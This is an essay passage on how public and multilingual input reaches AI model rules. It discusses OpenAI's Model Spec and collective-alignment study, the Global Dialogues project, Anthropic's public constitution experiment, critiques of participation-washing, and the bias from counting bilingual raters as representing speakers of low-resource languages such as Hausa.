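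### Who decides after the votes are in

Developers also write rules and train models to follow them. The best-known set is OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. It distinguishes hard rules, which users cannot override, from defaults, which apply unless somebody asks for something else. A Hausa speaker who dislikes a default can ask the model to behave differently, but she has to know that she can and ask in a language the model follows well.

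According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company may propose a change to the Spec, and a group of staff from different departments approves the final version. Dozens of employees have written parts of it. OpenAI says that public comments have led to many changes, but that its released models do not yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training lags behind the text. An outsider's comment can therefore influence a model through the Spec only if OpenAI revises the text in response and the model then follows the revision.

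OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to make the first step more systematic. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States and others in places such as Mexico, India, Kenya and South Africa. Participants ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree. Three of the responses represented different realistic opinions, much as in Zhang and colleagues' method, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth.

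Participants could explain their choices in their native language, but they had to be able to read English. A Kenyan could therefore explain in Dholuo why she liked an English answer. OpenAI would learn something about her reasons, but not about how the model should write or behave in Dholuo.

OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the reasoning model had learned from data related to human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the Spec.

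An average agreement rate of 80% could hide strong objections from a small group. If 1% of participants agreed with the model's rankings only 20% of the time and everybody else agreed 80% of the time, the average would be 79.4%. OpenAI also focused on preferences that were common across the whole crowd. It used two methods to turn disagreements into proposals. In the first, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. In the second, a model drafted changes and kept those that brought the Spec's rankings closer to the participants', which favours changes that most participants prefer.

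OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected others on principle or as impractical. It said that public input was less likely to change the rules with the most authority. Reviewers also considered risks that participants had no reason to think about, such as the use of a permissive rule for large-scale political manipulation, so requiring OpenAI to adopt every popular proposal would have had drawbacks. But OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, and it concedes that it may have misread what they wanted.

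OpenAI announced changes to the text of the Spec but did not report training a model with and without them, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the 1,000 people altered what ChatGPT writes. OpenAI has since published tests of how well its models follow the Spec, and newer models do better, but these tests do not measure what the public contributed to the text.

### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, runs a broader exercise in which participants do not have to work in English. Its *Global Dialogues* describes online sessions of 15 to 60 minutes in which people answer questions about AI and respond to one another's views. Prolific supplies the participants and Remesh supplies the discussion software. According to the organisation's *2024 Annual Report*, the first round involved 1,200 people from 68 countries in eight languages, and cost between a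 tenth and a hundredth as much as traditional methods. The organisation estimates that an in-person deliberative poll costs $1–2 million and a global assembly more than $10 million.

Covering 68 countries in eight languages is a clear improvement on using English alone, but most participants presumably used a language that many countries share. Recruiting through Prolific limits who can take part, as it did for PRISM. An average of 18 people per country is also far too few to draw conclusions about a language community within a country.

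The Collective Intelligence Project invites companies and governments to act as "committed audiences", which promise to consider the results but still make their own decisions. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute did this for its earlier assemblies in 2023 and 2024. Zarinah Agnew, the organisation's research director, writes that it also uses people's answers as a standard for evaluating models. An evaluation could embarrass a developer into changing a model, but it does not train the model directly.

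One of those earlier assemblies did lead to a trained model. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. The following year Anthropic said it had added a principle from the exercise, on respect for the rights of disabled people, to those it used for Claude 3. This is the clearest example so far of a public vote influencing a product, but the participants were Americans working in English, and the company chose the one principle from a longer list.

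### Taking part without power

Critics of participatory AI have long worried about arrangements like these. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation consults people to make a product look legitimate but keeps the decisions to itself. They also point out that much participation is work, such as labelling data, often done without recognition or fair pay. In *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane and colleagues see more promise in participation, and their cases include Masakhane and Māori campaigns for data rights. But they also warn that companies can co-opt participation, and they ask who mainly benefits from it.

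The charge applies to some of these projects. The volunteers who wrote Malagasy examples for Aya had no say in which languages Cohere's next model would cover, and it did not cover Malagasy. OpenAI's participants could not see or veto the final wording of a rule. Good pay does not give people this control either. Zhang and colleagues' annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, but Meta still decides whether to train any product on their choices.

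The main reply is that a group without data cannot have this kind of influence. If nobody has recorded what Tiv speakers prefer, even the most sympathetic developer can only guess, and a voting rule has no Tiv preferences to count. Other people can also use the data in ways its collectors do not control. Once a dataset is public, a university in Nigeria can use it, as far as the licence allows, to show that a model gives bad advice in Hausa or to train a better one.

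Both arguments can be right, since data is necessary for influence but does not guarantee it. The reply is weakest when a project treats data collection as its final step. Participants in a consultation had no weight, whatever their number, if the developer would have trained the same model had they said the opposite. Developers could make this checkable by publishing each proposal with their decision and reasons, and by training otherwise identical models with and without a group's judgments. Training both versions is expensive for a large model but feasible for a small one.

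Speakers would have more weight if they made some of the decisions themselves. OpenAI has suggested that future work could define several sets of defaults for people with different values. If Hausa speakers chose the defaults for answers in Hausa, English speakers could not outvote them on those defaults, though the company would still set the hard rules. The company would also have to decide which Hausa speakers to ask. Conitzer and colleagues mention methods for this, including random selection (as in citizens' assemblies), elected representatives, and letting people delegate their vote to someone they trust. These methods need an agreed list of group members, and no organisation keeps a register of Hausa speakers.

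### Speakers who disagree

One objection to sharing out influence by language is that speakers of a language do not have a single opinion. Zhang and colleagues' survey supports the objection, since it found every combination of values in each of the five countries. A Hausa-speaking doctor in Kano may have more in common with a doctor in Lagos than with a Hausa-speaking herder in Niger. Giving Hausa speakers more weight could just strengthen whoever is most prominent among them. Aya's volunteers were mostly young and mostly men, so extra weight for a language would have gone largely to those groups.

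The objection rules out treating a language's average as the view of everyone who speaks it. But English speakers also disagree, and developers still use their judgments. In the wedding example, 10% of the minority preferred the text message. A developer could keep that split in the target, and the weighting formula uses it without assuming that speakers share a view. Speakers do share a need for answers in a language they can read, and a single reward model for Hausa text will affect all Hausa speakers at once.

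How finely a developer can divide a language's speakers depends on the amount of data. With 5,000 comparisons in Hausa, a developer could look separately at women, older people and speakers in Niger. With only 100, this isn't feasible, and the best available step is to recruit varied raters and record who they are.

### Speakers heard through English

Another objection is that many speakers of low-resource languages also speak English or French, so English and French datasets may already include them, as the World Values Survey's English interviews in Nigeria did. A Yorùbá speaker who votes in English on a question about marriage is still expressing her own opinion.

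This is true as far as it goes, but bilingual speakers may differ from the rest. Let $b$ be the share of a language's speakers who can take part in English, $p_b$ the share of them who prefer some response, and $p_o$ the share among the others. Using only the bilingual speakers to represent everyone then gives an error of

$$p_b - \big(b\,p_b + (1-b)\,p_o\big) = (1-b)(p_b - p_o)$$

Suppose 30% of a language's speakers can take part in English, and 70% of them prefer response B, compared with 95% of the other speakers. Overall, 87.5% of speakers prefer B, but the estimate from English-language data would be 70%. Recruiting more bilingual raters would make that estimate more precise but no closer to the true figure. The error disappears only if nearly all speakers are bilingual or the two groups have the same preferences. The first condition may hold for Irish, whose speakers nearly all know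 English, but it is much less likely to hold for Hausa.

A bilingual speaker's vote in English also counts the same as any other English vote, so in the wedding example she is part of the 1% that moves the result by half a point. Unless the dataset records her first language, the developer cannot separate her from the majority or give her group more weight later. One extra question on the sign-up form would record raters' languages and let the developer compare bilingual raters with other English speakers. Asking some bilingual raters to judge the same answers in both languages would show whether their preferences change with the language. Neither step would show what people who speak no English think.
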